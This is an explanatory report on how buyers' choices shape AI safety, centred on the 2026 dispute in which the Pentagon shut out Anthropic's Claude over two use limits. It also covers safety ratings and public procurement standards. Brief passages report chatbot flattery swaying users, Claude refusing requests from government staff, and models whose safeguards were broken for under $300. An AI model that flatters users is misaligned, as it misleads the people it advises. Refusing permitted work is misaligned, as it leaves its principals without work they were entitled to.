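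Researchers could use a choice experiment to measure how much firms value safer systems. They would show purchasing managers pairs of systems with randomly chosen prices, ability scores, data terms and rates of misbehaviour, and ask which one the firm would buy. If managers were evenly split between two otherwise identical systems, one of which cost 10% more and misbehaved half as often, the typical manager would value that improvement at about 10% of the price. Public evidence of this kind on AI purchasing is thin, and vendors' own surveys are a poor substitute. Managers might also overstate how much their firms care about safety, so ideally researchers would compare their answers with what the firms later bought.

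### What better information would change

Firms' choices would probably change most, at least for harms that fall on the firm. In the earlier example, careful vendors disappeared because buyers would pay only 80 for a system that cost 85 to supply. Suppose an evaluator labels half the systems as safe and the label is right 90% of the time. A labelled system is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96 to a buyer, and careful vendors can sell at a profit again. They could do so even if the label were right only 65% of the time, since a labelled system would be worth 86. So a rating can be useful without being very accurate, provided vendors can't cheat on it, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its certification test.

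Information may do less against flattery. In the second imagined-dispute experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed their judgement just as much, so a general warning that "this is AI" is unlikely to help. A warning that a particular chatbot tends to take the user's side might do better, because flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. But nobody has shown that such a warning would change which chatbot people use, and GPT-4o's most loyal users kept asking for it after its flattery became widely known.

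Better safety ratings would probably have made little difference to the move in March 2026, because people were responding to a well-publicised quarrel. They might have strengthened the move slightly, since Anthropic also led the ratings.

For misuse, publishing better information could even backfire. A hospital that picks the model with the strongest safeguards does nothing to stop an attacker from using another one. Attackers can also consult the leaderboard the hospital used to see which models resisted attack, and find those that were broken for under $300.

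## What happens when an institution makes the choice?

When a large organisation chooses an AI system, it chooses for its staff and often for its contractors and their suppliers, because contractors have to accept its terms and pass them on. This puts it in a strong position either to reward a safer system or to reject one because its maker is cautious. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shut out Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to lift two limits on how the military could use it.

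### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The two sides mostly agreed on the facts she set out. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding.

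That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

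On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later remarked that the supply chain label implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while using the Act implied that it was essential to national security.

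Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that relied on them, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

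### How far the order reached

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude within days. The federal personnel office blocked it on the 27th, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Any employee at either agency who thought Claude was the safest assistant for her work lost access to it without anyone comparing it with the alternatives.

The removal memo also applied to every contract with the defence industry, current or future. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its own contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Some effects reached firms with no military work. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers asked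 Anthropic what the label meant for them.

Banning a product from part of a company's work can lead the company to drop it entirely. Suppose Claude is worth $10 million a year more to an engineering firm than the next best system, spread evenly over its work, and a fifth of that work is for the Pentagon. Dropping Claude from the military projects alone costs the firm $2 million a year. But the firm must then keep the staff, files and code for those projects separate from the rest, and be able to prove it. If that costs more than $8 million a year, the firm is better off without Claude. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider dropping it everywhere.

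Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, so refusing the clause could have cost the company at least twenty times that amount. The company's estimate assumed that Hegseth's wider ban on commercial dealings would stand, which it did not. Even so, any vendor considering a similar refusal has to take into account more than the loss of one customer.

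### Two courts, two answers

Because two laws were involved, Anthropic brought two lawsuits in different courts. Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in wartime procurement. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

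| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise "subvert" it | The same, or extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
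| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

The government's case rested on who would control the model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might change the model's behaviour in the middle of a war. He said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it wanted an exception to the limits, and he complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a live operation. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government's side, made the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), writing that the August ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty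 that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another vendor. She ruled that the government acted unlawfully when it went further and punished the company. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so its only remaining claim was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin traced that distrust to the company's statements in the press, because the same limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the measures were retaliation for protected speech.

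In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority focused on the restrictions that Anthropic admits it trains into Claude, noting that they had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The quarrel over the live operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). He left it to the president and the defence secretary to weigh the risks.

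To reach that result, the majority had to decide whether a company that openly enforces its own contract can "manipulate" a product. It held that the word means only to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, so what matters legally is "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and that the majority's reading would turn any contractor into a security risk if it enforced terms the Pentagon found too restrictive. This account of her reasoning comes from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words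 suggest a different meaning.

The different wording of the two laws explains some of the disagreement, but the judges also read the same events differently. One of the refusals in the record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. For the Pentagon's version of Claude, the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, or alter or switch off a model after delivering it, so Lin found no way for the company to sabotage an operation.

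Her evidence on motive is hard to rebut, since officials who truly feared sabotage would hardly have kept negotiating after the designation. The majority still has reason to worry, because a model can refuse an order in the field even if no one at the company that made it intended that. But every model trained to refuse anything poses this risk, including those the Pentagon bought instead, so it is a better reason to test all of them carefully than to exclude one.

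On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business with government and industry.

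### What replaced Claude

The Pentagon replaced one vendor with several. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, and that deal led many consumers to switch from ChatGPT to Claude. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the maker of Grok) to run AI on its classified networks.

OpenAI said that its deal allowed all lawful uses while protecting against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, partly through technical safeguards. Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that this was "safety theater". Each company benefits if people believe its account, and outsiders can't read the full contracts, so it's unclear how much protection the Pentagon removed by changing vendors.

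It is also unclear when the removal finished. Lin's account of the facts, issued five days before the 1 September deadline, gave no figure for how much of Claude remained. It cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, a month after the designation. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If those reports are right, the exclusion did not hold where the excluded vendor had something the buyer badly wanted.

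### What the dispute leaves open about safety

The case shows that an institution can exclude a system because of the limits its vendor sets, and can make the absence of limits a condition of doing business. It also complicates the hopeful view of easy switching. Buyers who can easily leave a vendor that is too careless can also leave one that is more careful than they would like. Hegseth could do without Claude because he had other vendors.

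Limits on use are only one part of safety. They are meant to prevent misuse, and errors in tasks that a system can't yet do well. A vendor that gives up every limit could still supply a model that makes fewer mistakes than one from a vendor with strict limits. Nobody in the dispute published a comparison of how often Claude and its replacements misidentify a target or invent a piece of intelligence.

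The Pentagon also had a safety argument, since a system that stops halfway through an operation can get soldiers killed. Its own rules set limits alongside those in contracts. A standing directive requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, whichever company supplies the software. The dispute was partly about who should write such rules and who should be able to change them. The Pentagon can revise its directive on its own, but it needed Anthropic's consent to revise the contract.

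### What other public buyers demand

Hegseth's "any lawful use" order is an unusual procurement floor because it set the minimum freedom a vendor must grant, not the minimum evidence it must supply. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the US government, proposed a similar licence term for civilian contracts.

Civilian agencies do have safety rules. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memos covering "high-impact" AI, such as systems that influence a person's benefits or medical care. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, and someone in the agency who didn't work on the project must review that assessment. Afterwards, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and give those affected a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system unless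 its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. A third memo, from December 2025, covers the political neutrality of language models and mainly calls for vendors to provide documents such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy.

England's National Health Service asks for evidence specifically about harm. A company that supplies health software must appoint a qualified clinician as its safety officer, log every hazard it can foresee, and write a safety case arguing that the remaining risks are acceptable. The hospital must then do the same for its own wards. This second step matters because, as American hospitals found with drug warnings, a good product can be installed unsafely. But both safety cases come from organisations that want the product to go ahead. In June 2025 NHS England warned hospitals and surgeries about AI note-taking tools that doctors were already using although they didn't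 meet the standards.

The EU's AI Act requires any organisation that deploys a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants or judges creditworthiness, to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, but the Act gives workers no right to refuse. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's legislators agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

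| Floor | Main evidence | Who tests the system | What happens if it isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies, high-impact AI | Test results and impact assessment | The agency | It must stop, unless its own AI chief grants a waiver |
| NHS in England | Hazard log and two safety cases | The vendor and the hospital | Mostly warnings |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Vendor's technical file, deployer's logs and oversight | Usually the vendor itself | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, once the duties start |
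| FedRAMP, US cloud security | Security assessment | An accredited outside firm | No authorisation |

Of these minimum standards, only FedRAMP, the American programme that checks cloud services before agencies use them, routinely brings in a tester who is neither the seller nor the buyer. The test covers security, so a model that gives wrong drug doses could pass. The vendor usually pays the assessor, an arrangement that Weil criticised. None of these standards yet routinely requires an independent test of how an AI system behaves.

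The Pentagon did run such tests. Before approving each new Claude model, the department and its cloud suppliers evaluated it on realistic prompts without Anthropic's supervision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government never explained why this testing would fail to catch the hidden biases it said it feared.

Neither the American civilian memos nor the AI Act would have settled this dispute, because both exempt national security and military uses. The buyers with the most dangerous uses for AI therefore largely set their own minimum safety standards. The Pentagon used the strongest enforcement in any of these examples, and used it to get limits removed.

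### Keeping options open

The February order happened to show how prepared different agencies were to lose a vendor. The General Services Administration's USAi platform offered models from several companies, so the agency could suspend Claude at once and leave the others running. The Department of Health and Human Services was still telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" while it was disabling Claude. The nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude. The health department seems to have been working out which tasks depended on Claude after the order, but an organisation that wants to be able to leave a vendor should know this beforehand.

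Switching a system off quickly is also easier than replacing it well. None of these agencies reported whether its staff made more mistakes or worked more slowly in the following weeks. Their speed is therefore good evidence that large buyers can stop using a vendor, but it provides little evidence of how much doing so disrupts their work.

A contract can reduce part of that cost. Suppose a firm pays 100 a year for an AI system under a two-year contract, and after six months it learns that a rival is much safer. Without an exit clause, it still owes 150. If it can leave with 60 days' notice, it owes about 17. But if rewriting prompts and retesting would take six months, it needs the old system for that long and pays 50 anyway. So a short notice period is worth much more to a firm that has already tried out a second vendor. The second American memo of April 2025 tells civilian agencies to ask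 for protection against lock-in, including clear prices and data that they can take elsewhere. The memo binds the agencies, and it gives vendors a reason to comply only if agencies insist.

Buyers should also consider what the vendor can change while they remain customers. The version of Claude that the Pentagon ran was fixed, and Anthropic could replace it only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon would test first. Most firms rent AI over the internet, where the vendor may update or retire a model on its own schedule. A firm can ask for a fixed version, notice before any change and the right to test the replacement. Large customers can often get such terms, but a dental practice with three subscriptions would need a trade body or an insurer to negotiate for it.

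Audit rights let a buyer, or someone it appoints, inspect the vendor's tests and records. In 2025 the European Commission published model contract clauses for public buyers of AI that include audit rights, but using the clauses is voluntary. The available evidence suggests that a right or duty to audit achieves little by itself. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and to publish the results. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, found published audits from only 18 of 391 employers, so job applicants could rarely find one to read. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, and employers had considerable freedom to decide that the law didn't cover them.

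Banks may provide a better test. Since January 2025, EU law has required them to keep exit plans and audit rights for the technology suppliers their most important work depends on, and financial supervisors can check that they do. If the rules work, banks should recover faster than similar unregulated firms when an AI vendor fails, raises its prices sharply or withdraws a model. Nobody seems to have made that comparison yet.
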